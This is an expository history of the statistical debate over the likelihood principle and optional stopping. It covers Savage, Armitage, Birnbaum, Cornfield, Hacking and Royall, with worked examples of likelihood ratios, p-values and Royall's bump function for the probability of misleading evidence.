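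Likelihood ratios can be manipulated in the same way if the investigator may choose the rival hypothesis after seeing the data. When the sample mean lies z standard errors from the null value, the best-fitting hypothesis, which sets the true mean equal to the sample mean, has a likelihood e^(z²/2) times that of the null. This ratio is 6.8 at 1.96 standard errors, 8 at 2.04 and 32 at 2.63. An investigator who keeps sampling and always compares the null with the best-fitting value is therefore certain to reach the benchmarks of 8 and 32 eventually. If the rival is named in advance and the null is true, the probability of ever reaching a ratio of k is at most 1/k. Much of the argument between 1959 and 1974 was about which of these two comparisons should be used to judge a theory of evidence.

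### Savage's case

On 27 and 28 July 1959, statisticians met at Birkbeck College, London, to discuss a lecture by L. J. Savage, a leading American advocate of Bayesian methods. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains an expanded version of the lecture and an edited record of the discussion.

Savage's argument began from the likelihood principle. If 6 flies out of 100 have red eyes, the likelihood of a red-eye frequency λ is proportional to λ⁶(1 − λ)⁹⁴, whether the investigator planned to examine 100 flies or to continue until the sixth red-eyed one. According to Savage, the meaning of the data would be the same even if the investigator admitted to having stopped because 6 in 100 seemed enough to overthrow a popular theory that only about 1% of flies have red eyes. The data would still favour a frequency of 6% over 1% by a factor of about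 357.

Savage accepted that an experimenter who keeps collecting data long enough can reject any true null hypothesis at any significance level. He concluded that a significance level is a poor measure of how much the data mean. Other statisticians had concluded that data collected in this way were worthless or needed special treatment.

Savage also expected the principle to simplify practical problems. In one of his examples, children with a serious disease come to a clinic at various times after its onset, and some leave before anyone knows whether they will survive for five years. If the five years are divided into short intervals, the likelihood depends only on how many children were under observation at the start of each interval and how many of them survived it. Arrivals and departures contribute a factor that does not involve the survival rates, so it cancels. Savage conceded that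 in practice their timing is probably related to how ill the children are. The factor might then contain information about survival and could not simply be dropped.

### Six heads in 20 tosses

The conflict with significance tests is easy to see with a coin. Suppose 20 tosses produce 6 heads, with the sixth head on the last toss, and let θ be the probability of heads. If the plan was to toss 20 times, the probability of 6 heads is

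$$38{,}760\;\theta^6(1-\theta)^{14}.$$

If the plan was to toss until the sixth head, the probability of needing exactly 20 tosses is

$$11{,}628\;\theta^6(1-\theta)^{14}.$$

The second constant is smaller because it counts only the sequences that end in a head. The likelihood functions under the two plans differ only in this constant, so under both the data favour θ = 0.3 over a fair coin by a factor of 5.2.

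To test whether the coin is biased towards tails, a frequentist calculates the p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the plan was to toss the coin 20 times, this is the probability of 6 heads or fewer, about 0.058. If the plan was to toss until the sixth head, it is the probability of needing 20 tosses or more, about 0.032. The same tosses are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

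The cancellation is general. Suppose the decision to stop after n observations depends only on those observations. Then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \text{ and stop} \mid \theta) = s(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i \mid \theta),$$

where f is the probability of a single observation and s is 1 if the rule ends the study at that point and 0 otherwise. Since s does not contain θ, it drops out of every likelihood ratio. The rule matters only if the decision to stop carries information about θ that the recorded data leave out. In 1963 Savage and two colleagues could think of no serious example, so they made one up: a man wants to know how often lions drink at a pool, and the lions chase him away.

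Nobody disputed this arithmetic. A frequentist can accept that s cancels in the likelihood ratio and still object that the stopping rule changes how often the ratio will be misleading.

### "Thou shalt be misled"

Peter Armitage, an expert on sequential medical trials, made that objection at the London meeting. He agreed that neither likelihood ratios nor posterior probabilities depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against them. Savage and colleagues record him as saying that if someone deliberately stops once the data are far enough from a hypothesis, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

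Armitage then asked whether Bayesians could escape the trouble that Savage had found in significance tests. If a Bayesian starts with a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values of a mean, the posterior distribution after n measurements is centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of one standard error. When the null value is 1.96 standard errors from the sample mean, only 2.5% of the posterior probability lies beyond it. Even if the null value is true, an experimenter who samples long enough is certain to reach that distance, or any other, and can therefore push the null value as far into the tail as he or she likes.

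Savage answered that this was impossible "under any interpretation", and compared it to building a perpetual-motion machine. His first example was an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Each ball is put back after it is drawn. Every red ball drawn multiplies the ratio in favor of the mostly red urn by 3, and every black ball divides it by 3, so the ratio exceeds 10 only if red gets three draws ahead of black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that red ever gets one ahead is 1/3, so the chance that it ever gets three ahead is 1/27. The probability that the experimenter never succeeds is therefore 26/27, which is above the minimum of 9/10 implied by the general limit.

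Mayo later called this a sleight of hand, because Armitage had not asked about two fixed hypotheses. But Savage then considered a case closer to Armitage's, with a broad prior around zero for a mean μ. If μ is negative, the probability that an experimenter can ever multiply the odds on a positive μ by ten is at most 1/10. This limit applies to the probability averaged over the negative values in the prior. Savage admitted that the experimenter is almost sure to succeed if μ is only slightly below zero, and certain to succeed if μ is zero or positive. He argued that someone with this prior felt very sure at the outset that μ was not close to zero, and so was not unduly likely to be fooled.

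That reply protects a Bayesian who really holds the prior, but not when μ is exactly zero, as in Armitage's case, because a broad continuous prior gives that single value no probability. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who defended the likelihood principle in the 1980s, conceded this for an experimenter who samples until a 95% interval excludes zero. Mayo quotes them as replying that the misleading is "solely from a frequentist viewpoint".

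David Cox raised a different difficulty at the meeting. Suppose a Bayesian does give zero some probability of its own and spreads the rest smoothly over other values. If a very large sample of n observations then has a mean close to zero, the only serious possibilities are zero and a narrow band of nearby values, roughly 1/√n wide. The prior gave that band very little probability, so Cox thought the Bayesian had partly prejudged the issue. He wanted to ask whether the data were consistent with zero without first deciding how improbable a tiny effect was. Savage agreed that the usual priors were often unrealistic but did not think this justified a test that conflicts with every possible prior.

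### Barnard's retreat

The most surprising contribution came from George Barnard of Imperial College, who by 1959 had partly changed his mind about stopping rules. He had proposed in 1947 that the stopping rule was irrelevant, and in 1952 he had explained the idea to Savage, who thought it scandalous at the time. Barnard argued then that a stopping rule is only an intention inside the experimenter's head, which nobody judging the experiment can know. By 1959 Savage had come to agree with the idea and could "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right".

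Barnard now held that the stopping rule was irrelevant when an investigator chooses among simple hypotheses stated beforehand, but relevant when the investigator asks whether the data agree with a single hypothesis. He imagined someone who sets out to demonstrate extrasensory perception by continuing the trials until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Knowing this plan, Barnard would consider how long the demonstration took, and he would judge the evidence very weak if it took a long time.

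Savage replied that the alternatives in this example were quite well specified, since any real effect would presumably raise the score, and only by a little. He also objected that Barnard's old argument had nothing to do with the number of hypotheses, because an intention is equally private whether the investigator has one hypothesis or several. Savage was right on that narrow point, but Barnard's new position does not depend on the argument from intentions. When simple alternatives are stated in advance, the 1/k limit holds under every stopping rule. With a single hypothesis, there is no fixed alternative with which to form a likelihood ratio.

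### Birnbaum's theorem

Savage derived the likelihood principle from Bayes' theorem, which gave frequentists little reason to accept it. In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum derived it from two principles that many frequentists found reasonable. The sufficiency principle allows an investigator to discard any detail of the data whose probability, given the rest, does not depend on the parameter. For example, if 20 tosses of a coin include 6 heads, every order of heads and tails is equally probable whatever the coin's bias, so the order is no evidence about the bias. The conditionality principle applies when an experiment is chosen at random. *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence* (Giere, 1977) illustrates it with two experiments that differ only in sample size. If a random device selects the smaller one, the evidence is the same as if the larger one had never been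 a possibility.

Birnbaum's proof can be followed with the coin. Suppose the investigator flips a second, fair coin to choose between tossing 20 times and tossing until the sixth head. The proof then takes three steps, which Duke University lecture slides set out line by line:

1. By conditionality, 6 heads in a planned 20 tosses is the same evidence whether the investigator chose that plan outright or by the flip.
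2. In the experiment that includes the flip, there are two ways to get 6 heads in 20 tosses with a head at the end of the second plan. Their probabilities are always in the ratio 38,760 to 11,628. Given that one of the two occurred, the chance that it came from the first plan is 10/13 for every value of θ. Which plan produced it is therefore a detail that sufficiency allows the investigator to discard.
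3. By conditionality again, the result from the second plan is the same evidence as if the investigator had chosen that plan outright.

The two results are thus equivalent as evidence, although their p-values are 0.058 and 0.032. The same argument applies to any two results with proportional likelihoods.

Mayo disputed the proof in a 2014 paper, arguing that a frequentist cannot apply the two principles together as it requires. Under conditionality, the frequentist must report the p-value for the plan actually carried out. The second step needs a calculation that covers both plans, and averaging the two p-values over the flip gives about 0.045 for either result. A frequentist who reports 0.045 has ignored conditionality, and one who reports 0.058 or 0.032 has not used sufficiency across the two plans. The statistician Philip Dawid replied that Mayo's version of conditionality differs from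 Birnbaum's, which states that two pieces of evidence are equal but doesn't specify which p-value to report. The three equalities do follow from Birnbaum's wording. That leaves open whether a frequentist has to accept the wording, which Birnbaum himself later decided was too strong.

The statistician J. W. Pratt told a story that makes the conclusion attractive. An engineer measures some electron tubes, and every reading is below 100 volts. A statistician analyses the readings, then discovers that the meter could not have shown more than 100 and says the analysis must change. The engineer explains that a second meter was available for higher voltages, which satisfies the statistician until they learn that the second meter was broken that day. It is hard to see why a broken meter that nobody needed should affect what the readings show about the tubes. The story is less persuasive about optional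 stopping, because an experimenter who stops at a favourable moment has used the stopping rule, and the rule determined which data exist.

### Edwards, Anscombe and Cornfield

Edwards, Lindman and Savage brought the argument to psychologists in 1963. They held that stopping rules are irrelevant to interpreting data, and called this the stopping rule principle. They thought it entirely proper to collect data until a point was proven or until time, money or patience ran out. They wrote that an experimenter who samples until the result is significant will reject any sharp null hypothesis with probability 1, "even though it be true", and they thought researchers should therefore stop using significance tests.

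F. J. Anscombe argued similarly in 1963 when he reviewed Armitage's book on sequential medical trials. In 1959 Savage had cited Anscombe among those who thought that a persistent experimenter's data needed special interpretation. Anscombe now called sequential analysis "a hoax" and held that experimenters may stop, continue or change their plans as they like if they report every observation fairly. He thought that when to end a trial was a practical decision, which should depend on how many patients would receive the worse treatment during the trial and how many would receive it afterwards if the trial reached the wrong answer. This view fits Royall's later separation of evidence from action, but it doesn't settle how a reader should interpret the data once the trial is over.

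Jerome Cornfield, an American biostatistician, attacked the assumption behind the frequentist adjustments, that hypotheses rejected at the same significance level have equal amounts of evidence against them. Etz (2016), in *The next steps*, quotes the 1966 paper in which Cornfield named this the α-postulate. Cornfield described a common situation in statistical consulting, in which an experimenter has just missed significance at the 5% level and asks how many more observations to collect. The experimenter would have published the first result if it had been significant, so a true null already had a 5% chance of rejection. Any second chance to reject raises that probability above 5%. No amount of further data could then give a rejection at the 5% level, however strongly it contradicted the null.

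As an objection to measuring evidence by significance levels, this is hard to answer. It does not show that error rates are irrelevant, because an investigator can plan for two looks and divide the 5% between them. Cornfield in fact gave a justification of likelihood ratios that uses error rates. Suppose an investigator chooses between two simple hypotheses and wants to minimise

$$w\,\alpha + \beta,$$

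where α is the probability of wrongly rejecting the null, β is the probability of wrongly keeping it, and w is how much worse the first mistake is. Rejecting the null on a result x adds wP₀(x) to this sum and removes P₁(x) from it. The investigator should therefore reject exactly when the likelihood ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x) exceeds w. The cutoff is the same for every sample size and stopping rule, and two results with the same likelihood function lead to the same decision. A fixed 5% level, by contrast, can demand rejection when the data favour the null.

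Cornfield also answered the case that Armitage had raised. Cornfield argued that people who worry about rejecting a true null must think it might be true, and should give it some prior probability. A result a fixed number of standard errors from the null then counts less against it as the sample grows. The next table illustrates this for measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The null, μ = 0, has a prior probability of one half, and the other half is spread over a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every result is 1.96 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.05.

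| Observations | Posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 |

An experimenter who needs 10,000 observations to get a p-value of 0.05 has thus made the null more probable than it was. The prior also gives real protection, because averaging over the spread-out alternative produces a single fixed hypothesis, to which the 1/k limit applies. The drawback is the one Cox had pointed out. If the alternative has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1, the same 10,000 observations leave the null with a probability of 0.32. A likelihoodist, who uses no priors, cannot give this answer without choosing weights for the alternative.

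### The rival that always fits

Hacking proposed in 1965 that an investigator should reject a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. Barnard (1972) reviewed Hacking's book in *The Logic of Statistical Inference* and objected that such a rival always exists, namely the hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, so for any sequence of 20 coin tosses it is more than a million times as well supported as the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

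Barnard still thought the law worked for comparing statistical hypotheses, but he thought Hacking had stretched it to cover tests of whether a single hypothesis fits the data. He also suggested that a hypothesis might need some measure of acceptability besides its support, since a simple linear law can be more reasonable than a weird mathematical function that fits better. Likelihoodists mostly treat that judgment as a matter of belief, as Royall later did.

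Royall considered the same difficulty with trick decks that each contain only one kind of card. Whatever card is drawn, the evidence favors one of these decks over a normal deck by a factor of 52. He admitted that this "seems unfair" but saw no reason to change the law. Someone who still believes the deck is normal after the draw started with a strong belief that it was.

This answer explains why the card should not convince anybody. Not every draw is evidence of trickery in general, either. When Rohde did the calculation with equally probable trick decks, the draw left the probability of an ordinary deck unchanged.

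Royall's answer works less well when two people report the same card and the same ratio, but only one of them named the card before the draw. Many scientists would regard that person's report as much better evidence, because a normal deck would rarely have produced the named card. Royall holds that both reports give the same evidence about the two decks, so a critic has to look for the difference in prior beliefs or in how the study was planned. In this example the deck is easy to check, because if it is normal, a second draw after replacing the card and shuffling will refute the trick-deck hypothesis with probability 51/52. The disagreement is more serious in a study that nobody can repeat.

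### Birnbaum's change of mind

Birnbaum had originally seen likelihood and error rates as compatible. In a 1961 paper on two simple hypotheses, he interpreted the values of the likelihood function as probabilities of error. A likelihood ratio of 8, for instance, is what a test with a 1/9 chance of error under each hypothesis would give, because 8/9 divided by 1/9 is 8. This interpretation did not depend on which experiment had produced the ratio. He planned to extend the analysis to more than two hypotheses.

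By 1969 he had rejected the likelihood principle, because it did not allow "useful appraisal, and thereby possible control, of probabilities of erroneous interpretations". The statisticians David Cox and David Hinkley credit him with an example that shows the problem. An observation X can be any whole number from 1 to 100, and a parameter θ can be any whole number from 0 to 100. If θ is 0, all values of X are equally probable; otherwise X always equals θ. Whatever the observation is, the matching value of θ is 100 times as well supported as θ = 0. When θ really is 0, some rival value is therefore certain to be favoured over it by a likelihood ratio of 100. For any one rival fixed beforehand, such as θ = 50, the probability of this is 0.01.

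This example has the same structure as the trick deck, but the rivals are ordinary values of a parameter, so they are harder to dismiss as absurd. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, defends the principle by arguing that the usual analysis of Birnbaum's example mishandles a nuisance parameter (a quantity in the model that is not the one of interest), and that there is no conflict once the analysis takes it into account. Giving the hundred non-zero values equal weight produces a likelihood ratio of 1, because their average then predicts every observation exactly as well as θ = 0 does. But the law supplies no reason to use those weights, and it still assigns a ratio of 100 when the single best value is compared with θ = 0.

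Replying to Edwards in *Statistical Methods in Scientific Inference*, Birnbaum (1970) wrote that if there was "one rock in a shifting scene" of statistical practice, it was what he called the confidence concept, not likelihood. Under this concept, a good method should seldom produce strong evidence against a true hypothesis and often produce it against a false one. Birnbaum did not think the official theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson contained this idea, because Neyman denied that tests measured evidence. Mayo (2014) writes in *Rejoinder* that many of the standard examples of conflict between the likelihood principle and the confidence concept, including optional stopping, come from Birnbaum.

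Pratt replied in *Decisions as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's Confidence Concept* (Pratt, 1977) that likelihood ratios meet Birnbaum's requirement for simple hypotheses, because of the 1/k limit, but not for composite ones. He also asked why the probability of "rejection" should matter so much to someone who was not really rejecting anything. Royall later answered Birnbaum in a similar way, confining error rates to the planning of a study. This gives Birnbaum the control he wanted for two fixed hypotheses, but not in the example with 101 values of θ, where the investigator does not know beforehand which comparison will matter.

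### Does a ratio of 8 always mean the same thing?

Hacking (1972) abandoned his own law for a different reason, in a review of Edwards's book *Likelihood*. He was still willing, for the sake of argument, to rank two hypotheses by their likelihoods, but he no longer believed that a given likelihood ratio represented the same strength of support in every problem. Edwards had said that scientists would learn what the numbers meant by using them, as visitors from a Fahrenheit country learn what 30°C feels like. Hacking did not object to that, but a thermometer measures the same thing everywhere, and the only argument he knew that likelihood ratios do so was Bayesian.

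In Hacking's example, an army numbers its tanks from 1 upwards, and the enemy captures one at random with the number 2,176. If there are N tanks, each number up to N has probability 1/N, so the best-supported total is 2,176, which is about 1.38 times as well supported as 3,000. His second case was a measurement of the width of a grating, with normally distributed error. A reading that falls exactly on one proposed width also supports it about 1.38 times as well as a width 0.8 standard deviations away. Hacking had "no inclination to say" that the support in the two cases was the same.

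The two kinds of problem also differ in how often they produce misleading evidence. For a ratio of 8, the rival total has to be 17,408 tanks and the two grating widths have to be 2.04 standard deviations apart. If there are 17,408 tanks, one capture in eight will have a number of 2,176 or less and give the misleading ratio of 8. If the less favoured width is the true one, the probability of a misleading ratio of 8 or more is only about 0.02. Someone who thinks a method's reliability affects the strength of its evidence therefore has a reason to say that the grating result is stronger.

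Royall's urns, in which three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, offer readers a common scale but do not meet this objection. Using that scale elsewhere requires assuming that 8 means the same in other problems. The better answer, for which Hacking made an exception, is that a ratio of 8 multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by 8 in every problem, so it has the same effect on anybody's beliefs about tanks or gratings. Royall relied on this connection when he described the law as the core of the Bayesian account of evidence. A likelihoodist can use it too, but then the claim that ratios are comparable depends on how they would change prior probabilities, which likelihoodists leave out of their reports.

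Hacking's second example was a single observation from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. Narrowing a distribution centred on the observation improves its fit, so the best-supported hypothesis is that the variance is zero. Hacking called this "monstrous". Setting a minimum variance does not help much, because the best-supported value is then that minimum.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating the observation as infinitely precise. If the instrument records to the nearest 0.01, a distribution with no variance gives the recorded value a probability of 1, and one with a standard deviation of 1 gives it at most about 0.004. The ratio is then about 250, which is large but finite. Zero variance is still another rival that fits perfectly, and Royall's answer to the trick deck applies. The observation favours zero variance over a variance of 1, but nobody has to believe that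 the variance is zero. A second observation with a different value would rule it out. The answer is adequate for this artificial case, though it again relies on a person's prior beliefs to dismiss an absurd hypothesis.

### The weak repeated sampling principle

Cox and Hinkley turned the objections into a general requirement in their textbook *Theoretical Statistics* (1974). Their weak repeated sampling principle rules out procedures that, for some possible value of the parameter, would give "in hypothetical repetitions, misleading conclusions most of the time". The principle is weak because it allows any error rate below a half and does not require the error rate to measure evidence. Sampling until the mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and then reporting the result as though the sample size had been fixed, violates even this principle, because the report is wrong every time if the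 true mean is zero. Cox thought the example was enough to refute the likelihood principle when the question is whether data are consistent with a null value.

Cox and Hinkley also saw that the difficulty disappears if the investigator compares zero only with a value fixed in advance. Royall later used this case to answer the objection about optional stopping, and the 1/k limit applies to it. At either of Royall's benchmarks the limit is at most 1/8, well below a half, so the law satisfies the weak repeated sampling principle for any such pair of values.

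A likelihoodist can also point out that the best-fitting value may be very close to zero. Suppose the true mean is zero, the standard deviation is 1, and the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting value over zero reaches 32 after 10,000 observations. The best-fitting value is then only 0.026. The same data favour zero over a mean of 0.1 by a factor of more than ten billion, so anyone who sees the whole likelihood function will learn that the effect, if there is one, is tiny. Optional stopping has therefore done little harm to an investigator who wants to know whether a treatment has a useful effect.

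Optional stopping matters more if the question is whether there is any effect at all. Cox had told Savage in 1959 that treating very small values as practically equal to zero was "a different issue", and in some fields the difference between a tiny effect and none is important. Any true extrasensory perception would be remarkable, even if it raised the score by a fraction of a percent. A likelihoodist can report that 0.026 is 32 times as well supported as zero and that no single comparison covers the composite hypothesis "some effect". A reader who takes the ratio as strong evidence of an effect will be misled, and with unlimited sampling the experimenter can be certain of producing such a ratio.

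## Royall's account of error rates in a planned study, 1997 to 2000

Birnbaum had rejected the likelihood principle because it gave investigators no control over how often the data would mislead them. Royall held that they can have this control and still measure evidence by the likelihood ratio alone, provided they use error rates only for planning. He set out this account in his 1997 book, *Statistical Evidence*, and in a 2000 paper, *On the Probability of Observing Misleading Statistical Evidence*, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. In his view, the probability of misleading evidence is a property of a study's design that helps an investigator decide how many observations to collect but gives no reason to adjust the likelihood ratio afterwards. According to the publisher's abstract of the book, the approach supplies the explicit concept of evidence that other schools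 lack and keeps their control over how often results mislead.

Royall drops the probability of misleading evidence after a study because it depends on results that did not occur. Saint-Mont quotes him as writing that a proper measure of evidence "should not depend on probabilities of unobserved values". Before a study starts, every result is unobserved, and an investigator choosing between 20 subjects and 60 has to consider all of them. The universal bound is little help with that choice, since it is 1/k for every sample size and does not cover weak evidence. Royall's paper gave a much sharper formula.

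### A 5% test of 1/4 against 3/4

Royall's contrast with Neyman–Pearson testing is the example of 30 trials with a success probability θ of 1/4 or 3/4. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio for 3/4 over 1/4 by 3, and each failure divides it by 3. After s successes the ratio is therefore

$$3^{\,s-(30-s)} = 3^{\,2s-30}.$$

With 1/4 as the null, the best 5% test chooses 3/4 in every row of this table.

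| Successes | Likelihood ratio for 3/4 over 1/4 | Probability if θ = 1/4 | Evidence at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/729 | 0.029 | Strong, for 1/4 |
| 13 | 1/81 | 0.013 | Strong, for 1/4 |
| 14 | 1/9 | 0.005 | Strong, for 1/4 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.002 | Weak |
| 16 or more | 9 or more | 0.001 | Strong, for 3/4 |

If θ is 1/4, about 95% of the test's wrong choices come at 12, 13 or 14 successes, where the data favour 1/4. This happens because the Neyman–Pearson method allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 1/4 and then minimises the chance of wrongly keeping it. With 30 trials the second error is already very rare, but the test still allows the full 5% for the first, which reduces the probability of the second to about 1 in 100,000. By Cornfield's weighting of the two errors, choosing 3/4 at 12 successes makes sense only if wrongly rejecting 1/4 is less than 1/729 as bad as wrongly keeping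 it.

The test's result also depends on which hypothesis the investigator calls the null. With 3/4 as the null, the best 5% test rejects it at 18 or fewer successes. Any result from 12 to 18 therefore leads to the rejection of whichever hypothesis is the null, even though 18 successes favour 3/4 by 729 to 1. Rohde gives a simpler example of this, in which some results are equally probable under both hypotheses and the best 2% test still rejects whichever one is the null. In another of his examples, a test has a 5% error rate and 99% power (the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true). The observed result is impossible under the null, but the test does not reject the null because the result lies outside its rejection region.

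Reporting a p-value in place of a verdict does not remove the conflict. At 15 successes the p-value against 1/4 is 0.003, although the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A frequentist can reply that 0.003 is a sensible warning here, because 15 successes in 30 trials fit neither hypothesis well, and the p-value against 3/4 is the same. The likelihoodist needs a third hypothesis to express that, such as θ = 1/2, which the data favour over each of the others by a factor of about 75. The p-value detects the poor fit without a specified alternative, which is the use Barnard had defended in 1959, but it does not show that the data favour 3/4 over 1/4.

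### Holding k fixed or holding the error rate fixed

In a Neyman–Pearson test at a fixed level, a larger sample reduces only the probability of failing to reject a false null hypothesis, while the probability of rejecting a true one stays constant. Royall's approach fixes the likelihood-ratio threshold k instead, so both error probabilities shrink as the sample grows. Blume and Choi identify this as an important mathematical difference between likelihood designs and hypothesis tests.

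Normally distributed measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 make the difference easy to calculate. Let the null be a mean of 0 and the alternative a mean of 0.5. If n measurements have the average x̄, the likelihood ratio for 0.5 over 0 is

$$LR = \exp\left[\frac{n}{2}\left(\bar{x} - 0.25\right)\right].$$

The ratio is 1 when the average falls halfway between the two means. A one-sided 5% test rejects the null when x̄ is at least 1.645 standard errors above 0, wherever the halfway point is. The standard error shrinks as n grows, so the cutoff moves towards 0 and eventually falls below 0.25.

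| Observations | Likelihood ratio at the 5% test's cutoff | Probability of misleading evidence for 0.5 at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.018 |
| 25 | 2.7 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1/72 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 1/640,000 | 0.00006 |

With 200 observations, the 5% test can reject the null on data that favour it by 640,000 to 1. The test still rejects a true null 5% of the time, while its chance of keeping a false one is about 3 in 100 million. Even in small samples, a result that only just reaches significance is weak evidence by Royall's standard, because the likelihood ratio against the null never exceeds 3.9, whatever the sample size or alternative mean.

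A frequentist who adopts Cornfield's weighted sum of errors avoids the drift in the table. Royall is therefore criticizing a convention, but a firmly established one. *Pure Likelihood Methods* (Rohde 2014) describes the Neyman–Pearson calculation as the default way to choose a sample size and reports that American agencies that fund and regulate research require it.

### The bump function

The probabilities in the right-hand column come from a formula that Royall named the bump function, after the shape of its graph. Let c be the distance between the two means in standard errors, which for n observations is

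$$c = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_0|\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the null is true, and let Z be the distance of the sample mean from the null value in standard errors, counted as positive towards the alternative. Z then has a standard normal distribution. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the alternative simplifies to

$$\ln LR = cZ - \frac{c^2}{2}.$$

The ratio is at least k when this is at least ln k. Dividing by c turns the condition into

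$$Z \ge \frac{\ln k}{c} + \frac{c}{2}.$$

Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the probability of misleading evidence is therefore

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\ln k}{c} - \frac{c}{2}\right).$$

By symmetry, the same formula gives the probability of misleading evidence for the null when the alternative is true.

For k = 8, the probability of misleading evidence is 0.005 when the hypotheses are one standard error apart, 0.021 at two, 0.006 at four and 0.0004 at six. Two very close hypotheses predict almost the same data, so a large likelihood ratio in either direction is rare. If they are far apart, the sample mean must fall more than halfway from the true mean to the false one for the ratio to be misleading, and that distance is large relative to the standard error. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* finds the same rise and fall when comparing two values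 of a physical quantity.

To find the peak, look for the value of c that makes the hurdle ln k/c + c/2 as low as possible. Its slope is −ln k/c² + 1/2, which is zero at

$$c = \sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

Both terms of the hurdle then equal half of √(2 ln k), so the maximum probability is

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{2\ln k}\right).$$

For k = 8 the peak comes at a distance of 2.04 standard errors and is 0.021. For k = 32 it comes at 2.63 standard errors and is 0.004. The universal bound allows 0.125 and 0.031, so in this setting it overstates the worst case by factors of about six and seven. Rohde also derives a simple upper limit on the peak,

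$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{2\ln k}\right) \le \frac{1}{2k\sqrt{\pi \ln k}},$$

which comes to 0.024 for k = 8 and 0.005 for k = 32.

The peak also gives the probability of misleading evidence when the alternative is chosen after seeing the data. At the worst distance, the likelihood ratio reaches 8 only if the sample mean is at least as far from the null as the false mean. Any sample mean that far out also makes the alternative equal to it at least 8 times as well supported as the null, while a sample mean closer in does not give a ratio of 8 for any alternative. The single most misleading alternative on one side of the null therefore misleads in exactly the samples in which some alternative on that side would. Blume and Choi conclude that, in a study with a single look at the data, an investigator who chooses a side beforehand and the best-fitting alternative on that side afterwards has a probability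 of 0.021 of finding a false alternative favoured by a factor of 8 or more. If either side is allowed, the probability doubles to 0.041.

This partly answers Birnbaum's example with 101 values of θ, in which the data were certain to favour some rival value over a true θ = 0 by a factor of 100. Neighbouring normal means predict similar data, so data that misleadingly favour one tend to favour its neighbours too, whereas each rival value in Birnbaum's example predicted a different observation. But this answer depends on the normal model and on examining the data only once.

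### Why the curve fits other models

The bump function is exact for normal data and approximately right for many other models in large samples. The logarithm of a likelihood for n independent observations is a sum of n terms, and so is its slope at the true parameter value, which statisticians call the score. By the central limit theorem, the score is close to normal when n is large. Near the true value the log likelihood is also close to a parabola. The logarithm of the ratio then has nearly the same form as before, cZ − c²/2, with

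$$c = |\theta_1 - \theta_0|\sqrt{n\,I(\theta_0)}.$$

Here I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, the average curvature that one observation adds to the log likelihood.

The bump function can be checked against an exact probability for 100 tosses of a fair coin, with a probability of heads of 0.6 as the alternative. Here c is 2, and the bump function gives 0.021. The likelihood ratio favoring 0.6 over 0.5 is at least 8 when there are 61 or more heads, and the exact probability of that is 0.018. Much of the difference arises because the number of heads must be a whole number.

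*A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* (2016), which applies Royall's approach to genetic studies, accepts a likelihood only if it meets two conditions. The likelihood ratio must eventually favour the true value over any false one by an arbitrarily large factor, and in large samples the probability of misleading evidence must follow the bump function. For any fixed pair of values, misleading and weak evidence both become rarer as data accumulate. The bump function's peak does not shrink, because there is always an alternative √(2 ln k) standard errors from the true value, although that alternative moves closer to the true value as n grows.

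Hacking's numbered tanks do not meet this condition. Suppose the enemy notes the numbers of n tanks seen at random, possibly seeing the same tank more than once. If no number exceeds M, the likelihood ratio for a total of M over a larger total N is

$$\left(\frac{N}{M}\right)^n.$$

If the true total is N tanks, the probability that no observed number exceeds M is (M/N)ⁿ, the reciprocal of that ratio. A misleading ratio of 8 therefore has probability 1/8 for totals that can produce it, however many tanks the enemy sees. The approximation fails because the parameter fixes the largest number that can occur, and the likelihood drops abruptly to zero there instead of curving smoothly. An investigator planning such a study has to use the universal bound or an exact calculation.

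### A study with 55 observations

For the design with means of 0 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, suppose the investigator wants a 0.90 chance of strong evidence for whichever hypothesis is true, with k = 8. That chance is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{c}{2} - \frac{\ln k}{c}\right),$$

because strong evidence for the truth requires the ratio to pass k in the right direction. A standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.90, so c/2 − ln k/c must equal 1.28. Multiplying through by 2c gives a quadratic equation with the solution

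$$c = 1.28 + \sqrt{1.28^2 + 2\ln 8} \approx 3.69.$$

Since c is 0.5√n, the required sample is (3.69/0.5)² = 54.5, or 55 observations. The remaining probability is mostly that of weak evidence.

| Observations | Strong evidence for the true hypothesis | Weak evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.008 |
| 17 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.021 |
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.019 |
| 35 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
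| 55 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The probability of misleading evidence never exceeds 0.021 in the table, so it hardly constrains the sample size. A study with 5 observations is as unlikely to mislead as one with 55, but it will almost always be inconclusive. The investigator needs 55 observations to avoid weak evidence.

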